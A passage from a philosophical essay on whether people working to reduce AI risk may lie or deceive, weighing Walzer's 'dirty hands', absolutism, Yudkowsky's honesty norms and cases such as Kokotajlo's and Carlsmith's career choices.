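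Coady argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that neither Ross nor a threshold deontologist can hold that an act is right and still wrong. If her duties, on balance, favour the lie, the lie is permissible, and nobody can accuse the liar of wrongdoing if she weighed those duties conscientiously. She may regret that they conflicted, but her lie is wrong only in the weak sense that it would have been wrong in other circumstances. Coady says the same of a utilitarian who follows a rule except in a dire emergency. He thinks that treating dirty hands as a threshold view would make the idea much less troubling, because lying in an emergency would become a routine matter of weighing duties.

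Coady is right that a threshold does not by itself leave any wrong behind. It determines when a prohibition gives way, and a theorist could still add that a wrong remains afterwards. Eggert defends a view that makes this possible, using the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Eggert accepts that diverting it is permissible, but on this view the justification comes from the number of people saved, which has nothing to do with the rights of the person on the other track, so that person still has a right not to be killed.

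One way to resist Eggert is to define rights more narrowly, an approach philosophers call specificationism. On this view, the insider's managers had only a right that she not lie to them without justification, and a justified lie does not infringe that right. Eggert objects that this turns rights into conclusions, when they are supposed to help us reach conclusions. This is a good objection, because a manager who wanted to know whether the insider could permissibly lie to him would have to answer that question before he knew whether his right applied.

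### Whether Ross can leave something owing

Ross himself held in *The Right and the Good* that someone who rightly breaks a promise will still feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and has a duty to make it up somehow to the person she let down. This need not concede Walzer's point, because a person can owe amends for an act that wasn't wrong. A driver who swerves through a neighbour's fence to avoid hitting a child ought to make sure the fence is replaced, but few people would say that the driver did wrong by swerving. Similarly, the insider might have to tell her managers the truth once the danger had passed, and help them repair the plans she had upset, even though she was right to lie.

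Ross can allow that the insider has a leftover duty to the managers without calling the lie wrong. A critic could ask how a duty that was never the insider's actual duty can leave anything behind, especially since "prima facie" suggests something that merely looks like a duty. Ross can answer that a prima facie duty is real even when another duty overrides it, just as gravity still pulls on a book that somebody is holding up.

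Ross has more difficulty explaining a full apology. The driver would naturally say "I'm sorry about your fence", but it would be odd to add "I shouldn't have done it." If the insider owes her managers an admission that she wronged them, Eggert can explain why, but Ross cannot easily do so. There is some reason to think she does owe it, because she needed her managers to believe something false and used their trust in her to make them believe it, whereas the driver had no use for the fence and would have been happier without it.

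### The insider's opinion of herself

Suppose the insider had excellent reason to expect that two more months of testing would prevent a disaster, and that no honest request would win that delay. Nielsen and Hare would say that she should lie and that she does nothing wrong by lying. A threshold deontologist would agree if the disaster was bad enough. All three would say that she should not lie if an honest warning would win the same delay.

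Nielsen, Hare and the threshold deontologist may disagree about the original case, in which the insider only hoped that somebody might find a fault or that people outside the company could prepare. Nielsen would have her compare the evils and choose the least. Hare would want her to distrust her own calculations, since a frightened person with a deadline is badly placed to do critical thinking, and a company needs safety testers who give honest estimates out of habit. The threshold deontologist's answer depends largely on whether a small chance of preventing an enormous harm can meet the threshold. If it cannot, the insider simply did wrong, and her guilt is not paradoxical.

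If the lie was justified, the three would still give her different advice about how to live with it. Nielsen would tell her that her distress is understandable but that she has no guilt to bear. She might even feel proud, if she thought of the rule against lying as a guideline and knew that most of her colleagues would have worried without acting. Walzer doubts that people who break such rules often feel proud. A threshold deontologist who followed Ross would expect her to feel some compunction and to look for a way to make it up to her managers.

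Hare would think her innocent, but he would not want her to stop feeling guilty altogether, because her managers will soon ask her for another estimate and guilt would discourage her from lying again. If one of them found out about the lie and asked whether she was sorry, she could sincerely say yes, even though she would later conclude, after thinking it over calmly, that she had done nothing to be sorry for.

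## The view that people working on AI risk should not lie at all

Walzer, Nielsen and Ross disagree about what moral burden, if any, the insider would carry after lying, but each would allow the lie if enough were at stake. Others would say that she should give her managers the honest estimate of one month, however frightened she was. If they are right, she has no dirty hands problem, because lying was never the right thing to do.

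People hold this view for different reasons, which affect the exceptions they will allow. Some think that lying is always wrong. Some think that a lie could be right in principle, but that the situations that would make it right hardly ever occur outside philosophical examples. Others accept that such situations occur but doubt that anyone can reliably recognise them.

### Augustine, Kant and the murderer at the door

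Absolutism is the view that some kinds of act are never permissible, whatever the consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all held this view about lying. Augustine admired a bishop named Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's officers. When they asked for the man, Firmus said he would neither lie nor betray him, and he kept to this under torture. His example shows that an absolutist about lying can keep a secret without deceiving anyone.

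Kant thought that a householder must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether the householder's friend is inside, partly because nobody controls what follows from a lie. Suppose the householder says that his friend has gone out, and the friend really has slipped out unnoticed. The murderer turns away, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant would hold the householder responsible for this death, but not for a death that followed from telling the truth. This argument is weak because the truth is far more likely than the lie to get the friend killed.

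Most people find Kant's conclusion hard to believe, and even some of his followers reject it. A review of Uwe Steinhoff's *On the Ethics of Torture* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions the Kantian who would lie to a Nazi hunting for Jews. Steinhoff's method is to take any act that seems always wrong and imagine a situation in which a reasonable person would have to allow it.

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended absolute prohibitions in general in a 1958 article, against contemporaries who thought any prohibition could give way if enough weighed against it. But one of her main examples was the prohibition on intentionally killing an innocent person, which is much easier to defend than one on lying. She also tied moral obligation to divine law, which is little help to an insider who does not believe in God. C. A. J. Coady points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy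 that appealing to divine law causes trouble for believers too, since God commanded Abraham to kill his son. Absolutists today usually defend only a few prohibitions, such as those on killing the innocent and on rape, and rarely include lying.

Suppose an armed intruder asked the insider which machine held a dangerous AI model that he wanted to steal. Very few people would object if she pointed to the wrong one. The example of the murderer at the door therefore seems to refute the claim that she may never lie to anyone. It does not show that she may lie to her managers, who have asked her a reasonable question and are not trying to harm anyone. A rule against lying to colleagues, legislators and the public could be consistent with the example, but it would need a justification other than absolutism.

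### Letting the heavens fall

Walzer respects absolutism but rejects it. He says that at the point of disaster it represents "a refusal to think about what it means for the heavens to fall". This objection is even stronger for AI than for war. Walzer calls the end of a community's way of life a greater loss than any we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself", which is what the advocate fears. If she could prevent it by telling one lie to one legislator, anyone who told her not to would seem to care more about her record of honesty than about everyone's lives.

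Absolutists can reply, as Coady notes, that they need not be indifferent to consequences, because prohibitions are only part of their morality. An absolutist can want the advocate to work as hard as she can to prevent extinction, so long as she does it honestly. Coady adds that absolutists' opponents also allow no exceptions to some principles, such as the utilitarian rule of always producing the best outcome. He thinks the conviction that murder or torture is always wrong has more authority than that rule. He seems to be right about torture, but the point is much less persuasive about lying, because hardly anyone is as sure that it is wrong to lie to a murderer.

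Hanna Levy-Haas gave a different answer in the diary she kept as a prisoner in Belsen. A fellow prisoner, whom she calls Professor K, argued that morality did not apply in the camp because the need to survive had replaced it. She replied that this meant betraying one's principles to save one's skin. She saw giving up those principles as part of the ruin people were trying to avoid. She was living through a disaster, so it is hard to accuse her of refusing to think about one. But she was talking about saving herself, while the advocate would be giving up her honesty to save other people, who might not agree that the advocate's honesty was worth more than their lives.

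Evan Sandsmark, a scholar of Catholic moral theology, thinks absolutism and dirty hands belong together. He argues that a person who does wrong out of necessity feels stained because she has violated an absolute prohibition, and that she should do penance even though she acted rightly. Coady objects that this strains the word "absolute", since the prohibition evidently does not bind her absolutely if necessity overrides it.

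Walzer has the stronger argument about lying. If one lie would save humanity, the advocate should tell it. But she is hoping for a duty to report accidents, and even someone preoccupied with human extinction can recognize that this duty alone would probably not prevent it.

### Shue's dreamland

The philosopher Henry Shue changed his mind about torture for a similar reason. In the 1970s he strongly opposed it but allowed that it might be permissible in some extreme circumstances. Shue (2006) withdrew this concession in *Torture in Dreamland* because he had come to see ticking-bomb stories as fantasies that distract people from moral judgement in the real world. He now opposed torture absolutely in practice, though this does not commit him to saying that it would be wrong in every hypothetical situation. Bob Brecher reached the same practical conclusion on purely consequentialist grounds.

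Walzer's own bomb story shows how many assumptions such an example requires. The officials must have caught the right man, he must know where the bombs are, he must tell the truth under torture in time, and there must be no other way to find the bombs. A real leader would rarely know all of that. Coady adds that since September 11, 2001, some intellectuals have readily accepted torture in emergencies that were far from supreme, so examples that seem to justify torture in a single case may lead people to accept it often.

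The insider's version of the ticking bomb assumes nearly as much. She would have to know that the model had a dangerous fault, that testers would find it in three months but not in one, that her managers would then fix it, and that they would have refused an honest request. But she could show her managers good evidence of a fault, so in most cases the evidence that would justify her lie might also make it unnecessary.

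Shue's argument does not carry over completely. People hid Jews from the Gestapo and lied about it, so justified lies exist outside hypothetical cases. A lie usually does much less harm than torture, and less extraordinary circumstances might justify it. A government that wants torture available for emergencies also has to train torturers beforehand, while anyone can lie without preparation. That makes an occasional lie less damaging than an occasional act of torture, but it also means that nothing delays a person who decides to lie.

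The argument is most convincing about lies that people tell because of a forecast, to someone who means no harm. That describes the insider's lie, the advocate's lie and the directors' secret funding, but not the lie to the armed intruder.

### Yudkowsky's corrupted hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, so he is unlikely to underrate the stakes. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he nevertheless argues that people should keep certain rules even when breaking them seems to be for the best. He says humans run on "corrupted hardware" because they evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they were doing it for everyone's good. A man's sense that his tribe would be better off with him in charge is therefore weak evidence that it would be.

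His remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power "even for the good of the tribe". He chose this wording because, if the rule covered only what seems good for the tribe, the man would reply that his seizing power really would be good for it.

Yudkowsky justifies such rules by their consequences, and calls his position consequentialism one level up. He argues that people who let the end justify the means tend to do awful things, so people who care about consequences should not reason that way. Someone asked whether to kill one person to save five could reply that, with a human brain, he can never be certain that the killing would save them. Yudkowsky thinks this reply is a dodge, because people can be forced to make such choices.

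The people in the three invented cases each gain something by deception. The insider gains control over a release date that her managers are supposed to set. The directors gain influence without having to answer questions about their money. The advocate avoids looking like a crank, which benefits her whatever happens to the law. These gains give them reason to distrust their calculations about the consequences, though they may still be right. Deception also cuts them off from people who could correct them. If the insider openly asked for two more months, a colleague might tell her that the extra time would achieve nothing.

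Bias can also run the other way. An insider afraid of losing her job has a selfish reason to do as she is told, and someone who refuses to lie may mainly want to think well of herself. Yudkowsky accepts that creatures who exaggerated the harm of acts that benefited them would need the opposite rule. His argument therefore depends on a factual claim about which way people usually err. That claim is plausible for people who want power, but he gives less reason to believe it about conscientious employees tempted to tell a single lie.

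### Exceptions a person could defend in public

Yudkowsky does not rule out all lies. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), he says that he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic. Refusing to confirm or deny anything would not help, since the officers would search the house. He proposes that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and that, if asked, they also tell the truth about when they would lie. He insists that this is "not an escape hatch", and that people should be willing to defend every exception in public as a situation in which even unusually honest people ought to lie.

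The insider's lie seems to fail Yudkowsky's test, because if she announced that safety testers should triple their estimates whenever they were worried about a model, her managers would rightly stop relying on her. A householder, by contrast, could announce that he would lie to protect fugitives from murderers, and most people would think better of him.

He worries that exceptions weaken a rule, because people tend to disregard any rule that nobody calls absolute. His own essay shows how this could happen. He asks himself whether he would lie to hide a bank robbery he had committed during a temporary mental breakdown. He answers that he would try not to say anything false, but might conceal the robbery, because he has important work that he would not want ruined. He would tell the people it directly affected and give up some positions of trust. This answer is admirably frank, as his code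 requires. But "my work is too important to lose" is the kind of thought that a person with corrupted hardware should distrust, and the insider, the directors and the advocate could all have it.

Another difficulty is that people can mislead without saying anything false. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that ordinary language is so ambiguous that avoiding literal falsehood may achieve less than he hopes. The directors' citizens' group, for example, might mislead people without ever publishing a false sentence. A useful rule for people working on AI risk would have to forbid both false statements and arrangements designed to mislead.

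Gabriel Alfour, who has criticised dishonesty among people worried about AI, avoids this problem by defining lying very broadly, to include omissions, misdirection and anything else that predictably leaves people with more mistaken beliefs. He allows some exceptions, such as lying to a murderer or to people who pry into one's private life. But he thinks that simple rules like "don't misrepresent your beliefs" are very hard to improve on, and that people feel cleverer than the rules much more often than they are. In his view, someone who thinks she has found a good reason to break the rule in her own case is probably mistaken, and should keep the rule now and look for the mistake later.

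Alfour wants especially high standards when the subject is human extinction. He thinks people could coordinate much better if AI researchers and developers said publicly what they believed, and that each person who does so makes it easier for others to agree. This counts heavily against the advocate's lie. When she tells the legislator that she isn't worried about extinction, she gives him one more reason to think that sensible people aren't worried, and the next campaigner who admits to worrying will sound more like a crank.

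### What the three could do openly

The insider can tell her managers that the test takes one month and ask for three, giving her reasons. If they refuse, she can put her objection in writing, or decline to run the test on a schedule she considers unsafe. She can also resign and say why. Staying on and deliberately working badly, as a 2026 call urged OpenAI's staff to do, would be dishonest, because her managers would still believe she was trying.

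The directors can publish a list of the group's donors with the foundation at the top. Some legislators would then discount what the group says, but its volunteers could still truthfully say they believe it. The directors could also argue for stricter laws under their own names, though legislators may be less interested in hearing from them.

The advocate can say that she does fear extinction, and that a duty to report accidents would be worth having even if she is wrong. She could mention that Geoffrey Hinton shares her fear, which might make her sound less eccentric. Declining to answer would be honest too, but the question is so direct that the legislator would probably take a refusal as a yes.

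Some employees of AI companies have publicly stated unpopular views, including support for a global pause. Others doubt that speaking out helps, because they expect that nobody would notice, or that their employers would notice and listen to them less about safety. A researcher who keeps quiet for that reason is not deceiving anyone, unless she gives the impression that she is content with how things are going.

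Any of these honest courses could fail. The managers might release the model after a month, and the legislator might send the advocate away. Kant would not think this affected whether they should lie. Shue's and Yudkowsky's arguments against lying rest on how such choices turn out in practice, so they would be weaker if honesty regularly failed where deception would have worked.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

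An insider can resign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts his equity at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

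Signing would not have been a lie. But when a former safety researcher says nothing critical, people may assume he has no criticisms, especially if they don't know he promised to keep quiet. Kokotajlo wanted to keep his "freedom to speak up". He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, and he said so publicly.

He appears to have kept the equity. After Vox reported the exit terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun in Business Insider. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, unless the obligation was mutual. So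 he probably lost no money by refusing, but he could not have known that at the time.

Kokotajlo has used his freedom to speak publicly about OpenAI. He told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. He and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for protection for researchers who warn the public about AI. Fortune reports that he and former colleagues later signed an open letter about OpenAI's plans to become more of a for-profit company, and joined a court brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

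It is hard to say whether any of this has made AI safer. Still, Kokotajlo risked his own savings, while the insider's lie would risk her employer's money without its consent. His willingness to lose so much also gave people reason to believe he was sincere. If the insider lied about the test and later resigned to warn the public, her managers could truthfully reply that she had already deceived them about safety.

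## Whether only public officials may do wrong on others' behalf

Kokotajlo spoke only for himself, but the insider, the directors and the advocate would be deceiving people for everyone's sake, although nobody elected or appointed them to do it. Some philosophers think this matters a great deal. A head of government who lies to prevent a disaster does it for the people who put her in office, and they may share responsibility. A private person who tells the same lie for the same reason seems to have nobody to share that responsibility with.

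### Why politicians might be a special case

Walzer asks why people think politicians are worse than everyone else who hustles and lies to get ahead, and he gives three reasons. Politicians claim to act for all of us, even in our name, while winning power and glory for themselves. They rule over us, which includes taking risks that put some of us in danger. They also use and threaten violence against their own citizens and foreign countries.

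The insider and the advocate resemble public officials only in claiming to act for others. The directors come closer to politics because they want a law that the state would enforce against companies that never agreed to it.

Walzer also thinks politicians may have no right to keep their hands clean, whereas the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions that might force us to do terrible things.

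None of this shows that only officials can get their hands dirty. The candidate in Walzer's first example holds no office when he makes his deal with the ward boss. He has only his supporters, to whom he committed himself by deciding to run. Walzer also discusses *The Just Assassins*, Camus's play about terrorists in Tsarist Russia who kill and then go willingly to their own executions. Walzer finds Camus's account the most attractive of the three he considers, and its heroes hold no office either.

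*Dirty Hands as a Weapon of the Weak* (Demetris Tillyris, 2023) discusses everyday resisters, who are even further from high office and also rely on subterfuge and betrayal. But they are usually resisting someone who is wronging them, and the insider is not.

### Acting in the people's name

Philosophers who tie dirty hands to public office usually rely on authorisation, in which people permit someone to act in their name and so may share responsibility for what is done. In *Political Ethics*, Thompson (2018) argues that because officials act for the rest of us, they take on rights and duties that ordinary citizens lack. These duties may permit or even require them to lie, keep secrets or use force when it would be wrong for a private person to do so. He thinks Walzer and his critics both overlook that a democratic leader acts in the citizens' name and with their implicit approval. Thompson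 would treat a leader's decision that lacks democratic legitimacy as an abuse of power, not a moral dilemma. By that standard, the insider's lie would look like a small abuse of power, since no citizens have authorised her to act for them.

Martin Hollis thought that voters in a legitimate state share their political leaders' dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark: "When their hands get dirty, so do ours." His *Dirty Hands* (1982) begins with the Glencoe massacre of 1692. Two companies of soldiers had lodged for a fortnight with the MacDonalds of Glencoe, who had just sworn allegiance to King William and who treated their guests well. Before dawn on 13 February, in a blizzard, the soldiers attacked their hosts.

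The example also shows a difficulty for any theory of authorisation, because the MacDonalds were the king's subjects too. Even if his government had been a modern democracy and every MacDonald had been registered to vote, it would be very strange to say that they had helped to authorise their own murder. A similar difficulty arises when a government lies to its citizens, because the people it wrongs are the same people who supposedly gave it permission.

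Archard (2013), in *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, treats secrecy, authorisation and wrongfulness as separate questions when working out how far the public shares in an official's wrongdoing. He supports his claim about authorisation by appealing to a division of labour. A community needs some people to govern, as it needs others to teach or build, and he thinks each role brings its own moral permissions and duties. Citizens who give someone the job of governing therefore also give her its permissions, and they share in the wrong she does when she uses them.

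### What a role can permit

Coady replies that a role has moral authority only if ordinary morality supports it. A Mafia hit man may have to murder informers to keep his job, but nobody thinks he has a moral duty to do it. Even the duties of a respectable role give way when enough is at stake. In the Tarasoff case, a counsellor at the University of California, Berkeley, learned that a client planned to kill his former girlfriend. The counsellor told the police, who investigated but took no further action. The client killed her, and a court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family, although counsellors must normally keep what clients tell them confidential.

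Coady points out that the emergency in this case made a special duty yield to general morality. Defenders of dirty hands who rely on the politician's role need the role to override general morality in an emergency, so they would have to show that politics is unlike every other job. The case also suggests that the insider could break her company's confidentiality rules to warn people in danger, but it gives her no reason to think she may tell her managers something false.

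Coady also denies that authority to govern includes authority to use every means. A shopkeeper who hires a debt collector has not agreed to let him torture the debtor, even when nothing else will get the money back. Coady thinks very few political decisions are momentous enough to support the objection that the stakes in politics are far higher. Leaders who get their hands dirty also often break the law or the promises that won them the election, so it is hard to see how the voters' consent could cover what they do.

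Thompson wrote that the politician with dirty hands acts "not only in our name but on our principles". Coady asks whose principles these are. He imagines leaders who torture an innocent child to make the child's parent reveal where a bomb is. Citizens who believe both that this is wrong and that a good leader should do it share in the guilt. But some citizens will think the leaders should have refused, and others will think torture in such a case is not wrong at all. Coady finds it implausible that either group has dirty hands merely because they are citizens.

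These are strong objections to the idea that an election licenses wrongdoing. But they do not refute the more modest claim that officials, unlike everyone else, have a duty to protect particular people and must answer for failing in it. If Coady is right, a prime minister has less permission to lie than Thompson thinks, but that does not give an insider such as a safety tester any more permission.

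### Consenting to a lie

Voters can knowingly approve a tax or even a war, but not a lie that is being told to them, because anyone who knows enough to approve the lie is no longer deceived by it. If the legislators knew that the directors' foundation paid for the citizens' group, the secret funding would stop working.

People can, however, agree beforehand to a kind of deception without knowing when it will happen. Drivers can support the use of unmarked police cars, and a company's managers can let the security team send staff fake scam emails to see who clicks on them. Efthymiou's *Political Lying in Newey and Bellamy* sets out Glen Newey's version of this argument. Citizens may vote for a policy, such as one on official secrecy, that nobody can carry out without lying to them. Newey concludes that respecting their autonomy means carrying out the policy, including the lies it requires.

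This works when people have chosen the policy and understood what it involves. People who vote for safer AI do not thereby approve whatever deception somebody later thinks safety requires, just as hiring the debt collector did not authorize torture. It is hard to find even vague approval in the three invented cases. The insider's company hired her to give honest estimates, and no legislature has decided that campaigners may mislead it about their fears.

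The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a test for whether to lie in cases where nobody has consented. As Stein restates it for counsellors in *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a person should first look for a truthful alternative and take it if there is one. If there isn't, she should consider the moral arguments on both sides. If she still favours lying, she should ask how the public would react if it knew what she had done and why, and lie only if people would understand and accept her choice.

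Kant held an earlier version of the idea. He thought it unjust to act towards others on a principle that would fail if everyone knew about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) contrasts Kant with the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who allowed that an act might be right only so long as it stayed secret. Someone tempted to deceive others for the sake of safety may well find Sidgwick's view more appealing than Kant's.

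Bok's test rules out all three invented lies at the first step, because an honest course was open in each case. But suppose the insider had already asked for more time and her managers had refused. The public might then approve of her lying to them, since it would get whatever safety the delay provided without being deceived itself. The managers might still reasonably object. So the test can expose a lie that only the liar would defend, but public approval is a poor substitute for the consent of the person being lied to.

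Thompson looks for accountability as well as consent. In judging a political deception, he would consider how important its goal is, whether there were other ways to achieve it, who is deceived, and whether the deception can be kept from spreading to officials' other activities. He would also ask whether anyone could approve it in advance or discover it later. Later discovery seems the most useful for lies. A minister who deceives the public about a rescue mission can explain herself to parliament once the hostages are home, and voters can remove her if they don't accept her explanation. Thompson is particularly wary of concealment because it stops citizens from judging a government's other wrongs.

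Later review needs someone to carry it out. Nobody can vote out a foundation's directors. They could promise to reveal their funding after the law passed, but repealing a law is much harder than declining to pass it. The insider's managers could hold her accountable to some extent by dismissing her, but she is relying on them not finding out.

### Whose mandate the three people have

The insider has a mandate, but it comes from the people she is deceiving, who gave her authority over the test so that they could rely on her estimate. Her company may also have published promises to put safety first, and she could argue that she is keeping them better than her managers are. Such promises would give her good grounds for objecting, perhaps even for refusing to run the test. They would be weak grounds for giving a false estimate, because a company that wants its staff to take safety seriously has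 even more need to know what its testers really think.

The directors' authority comes from the foundation's donors and its charter. These can entitle the directors to spend money on a campaign, but the donors cannot give them a right to deceive a legislature, because the donors have no such right themselves. The advocate's position is a little better if her organisation has members who share her fears and have asked her to get the law passed, because she then resembles Walzer's candidate, who owes it to his supporters to try to win. Her members might even object to her telling the truth, but they can release her only from duties she owes to them, and she owes the honest answer to the legislator.

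All three would probably say that they are acting for humanity. This may be true in the sense that a stranger who pulls a child out of a river acts for the child. Nobody asks whether the stranger was authorised, but she acts for the child's benefit, not in the child's name. If she stole a boat to do it, the boat's owner would not become responsible for the theft merely because he was also glad the child survived.

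Humanity is also a difficult client to represent, because it cannot meet to instruct the insider or dismiss her. It includes the managers and the legislator, as well as the many AI researchers who think extinction very unlikely. She might argue that everyone would agree to the lie if they knew what she knew, but they would have to decide whether to trust people in her position generally, including those who are just as sincere but wrong about the danger. They could not limit their permission to people whose forecasts are correct, because no one can tell in advance who those people are.

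Many people who worry about AI complain that a few companies are making a decision for everyone without asking. The insider would be doing the same on a much smaller scale. The scale matters, since a two-month delay is far less serious than a risk of extinction, and she could fairly say that the companies did so first. But if she objects to unaccountable decisions as such, she cannot consistently cite humanity as her authority for making one.

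The insider may still be right to lie in some extreme case, and if Walzer is right about private life, she would then have dirty hands. But the wrong would be hers alone, because she could not claim, as a minister sometimes can, to have acted in other people's name.

### Groups without a state

In his writings on war, Walzer also considered whether a group without a government could ever claim the exemption he gives to states in a supreme emergency, his term for an imminent and overwhelming danger. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he was inclined to let soldiers and statesmen override the rights of innocent people to save their political community, though "not without hesitation and worry". He noted that we do not usually let individuals attack innocent people even to save their own lives. Communities seem to have larger prerogatives, but he was not sure he could explain why without giving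 communal life a kind of transcendence he did not believe it had.

Coady challenges Walzer on this. A mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may feel the force of necessity as strongly as any government does. Political communities without a state can also face destruction. Walzer had dismissed as a pretence terrorists' claim that they had no alternative, but was less sceptical when governments said the same.

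Walzer later softened his position. In a remark published in 2004, he allowed that terrorism might be justified in a supreme emergency, but only if the oppression was genocidal. Two years later he imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s. He assumed for the example that the attacks were likely to stop the mass murder of the Jews, though he thought that in reality they would not have been. This time he called the attacks excusable but not justifiable. Coady thinks Walzer leaves the change from "justified" to "excusable" unexplained, and Walzer does seem to have been unsure what he wanted to say.

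Walzer's examples give the most support to people whom every public authority has abandoned or attacked. The Jews of occupied Europe had no government to turn to, and the state that ruled them was murdering them. The advocate, by contrast, lives under a legislature that could act on the danger, and she would be deceiving a member who was listening to her. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might find the concession encouraging, since extinction would be worse than any genocide and a lie is much milder than killing civilians, but these comparisons don't account for that difference.

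### Working for a company one thinks dangerous

People concerned about AI risk have to decide whether to work for the companies that build the technology much more often than they have to decide whether to lie. Some philosophers describe a version of this choice as a dirty hands problem. A scholar who thinks that large technology companies do harm could take a job at one and try to change it, accept its research money, or use its platforms to spread her criticisms. She would gain influence, but she would also strengthen the company, which could point to her as proof that it takes ethics seriously. If she stays away, her conscience is clearer, but she may find that nobody listens to her.

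The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein's term "spattered hands" fits most of these cases better than "dirty hands". She studied aid organisations in places such as the refugee camps of the Congo, where armed factions exploited the food and medicine that the organisations brought. Leaving would have meant abandoning people who were suffering, but staying would unintentionally help to prolong the fighting. Rubenstein argues that these organisations have spattered rather than dirty hands, because they do not intentionally do harm to prevent something worse, and other people's actions contribute to the harm.

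Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy since 2019, faced the choice in November 2025, when he left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives reasons that could easily have led someone else to turn the job down. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in this, and that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

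Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since a leading AI company is unusually well placed to share evidence of danger, set good industry practices and support regulation. But he also thinks it could be right for him to work there even if the company did more harm than good. A new employee usually adds a little to whatever the company is already doing, so a job at a harmful company will usually be harmful, but a particular person's work may be an exception. Carlsmith recognises that this would not settle whether the job was morally permissible. On that question he relies on a fairly strong intuition about people he knows who do safety work at AI companies.

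Opponents of such jobs think the exceptions are much rarer than people who take the jobs suppose. They argue that most safety research at AI companies helps the companies go on building more powerful systems, or gives them an excuse to, and that no new recruit can steer a large organisation against its commercial interests. They also say that someone who joins to raise the alarm may never see the important information, because senior staff will keep it to themselves, and that she will probably get only one chance to use whatever she does learn. They advise engineers to work on policy or for independent safety organisations. One reader told Carlsmith that his post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

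Military ethics has a similar dispute. Victor Tadros has defended joining a war one knows to be unjust in order to make sure the army fights it with more restraint. Coady replies that a single soldier could hardly expect to do enough good to make up for the wrongs his officers would press him to commit. Coady's doubt also applies well to employees, particularly junior ones, except that an employee can resign far more easily than a soldier can desert. Carlsmith says he will leave if he decides the job was a mistake.

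Whoever is right about the job, Carlsmith does not have dirty hands in the strict sense. If Anthropic wrongs people by exposing them to this risk, he contributes to the company's wrong, which is complicity. "Spattered" may slightly understate his part, because the aid workers never wanted the militias to have the food, whereas Anthropic's staff build the product that the company means to sell. The staff also could not easily plead ignorance. Thompson argues that people in organisations should expect certain common failures, such as safety suffering when there are strong incentives to finish quickly. Carlsmith does not plead ignorance, and says that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should face the danger directly.

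He also deceives nobody about his views. He wrote the post partly so that people would not take his joining Anthropic as an endorsement of everything the company does, and he showed it to the company's communications staff before publishing it. He agreed to get approval before writing publicly about his work there, but he can write freely about other matters if he makes clear that he speaks for himself.

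An engineer might take a similar job under false pretences, saying at her interview that she admires the company's plans when she really wants to pass news of its progress to friends outside, or to slow the work down by doing it badly. She may have the same fears as Carlsmith, but she herself would be wronging her employer and colleagues. If her deception were nevertheless the right thing to do, she would have dirty hands in Walzer's sense.

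## Whether deception is ever necessary to reduce AI risk

An engineer who lied to get a job at an AI company would probably say that she had to, and so would the insider, the directors and the advocate. If the lies were not necessary, they were not right on balance, and so were not cases of dirty hands. Almost any lie can seem necessary to the person telling it, so it helps to have a standard for judging necessity. Walzer proposed one, though only after changing his mind about how often necessity arises.

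### From the ward boss to supreme emergency

In 1973 Walzer thought that politicians regularly faced such choices. He wrote that it was easy to get one's hands dirty in politics and "often right to do so". Part of his explanation was that politicians who would like to be honest must compete on terms set by rivals who will lie for power and glory.

Four years later, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer applied the same idea to a much rarer situation. After France fell in 1940, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Britain's only means of attacking Germany were bombers that could not aim at anything much smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that reached their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer concluded, with misgivings, that Britain could bomb German cities for as long as defeat seemed close, even though this meant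 deliberately killing innocent people. By 2004 he was saying that dirty hands are not permissible "when anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him.

In *Emergency ethics*, Walzer (2006) explains why he wanted the standard to be so high. He thinks people weighing harms against benefits in politics and war find it too easy "to juggle the figures". They exaggerate the benefit to themselves and play down the harm to others, and nobody has a unit for measuring how wrong a murder is. He therefore argues that rights should normally settle the matter, and that consequences should override them only when a disaster is so large and so close that no fine calculation is needed. He compares this to a jury in a capital case, which looks for overwhelming certainty rather than a 51% probability of guilt. He adds that citizens should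 be sceptical of leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed".

In his 2023 interview, Walzer agreed that the threshold is lower in peacetime, and lying to a legislator needs less justification than bombing Hamburg. But someone who says she had to lie because humanity might die out is claiming to be in an emergency, so it is fair to ask whether she is in one.

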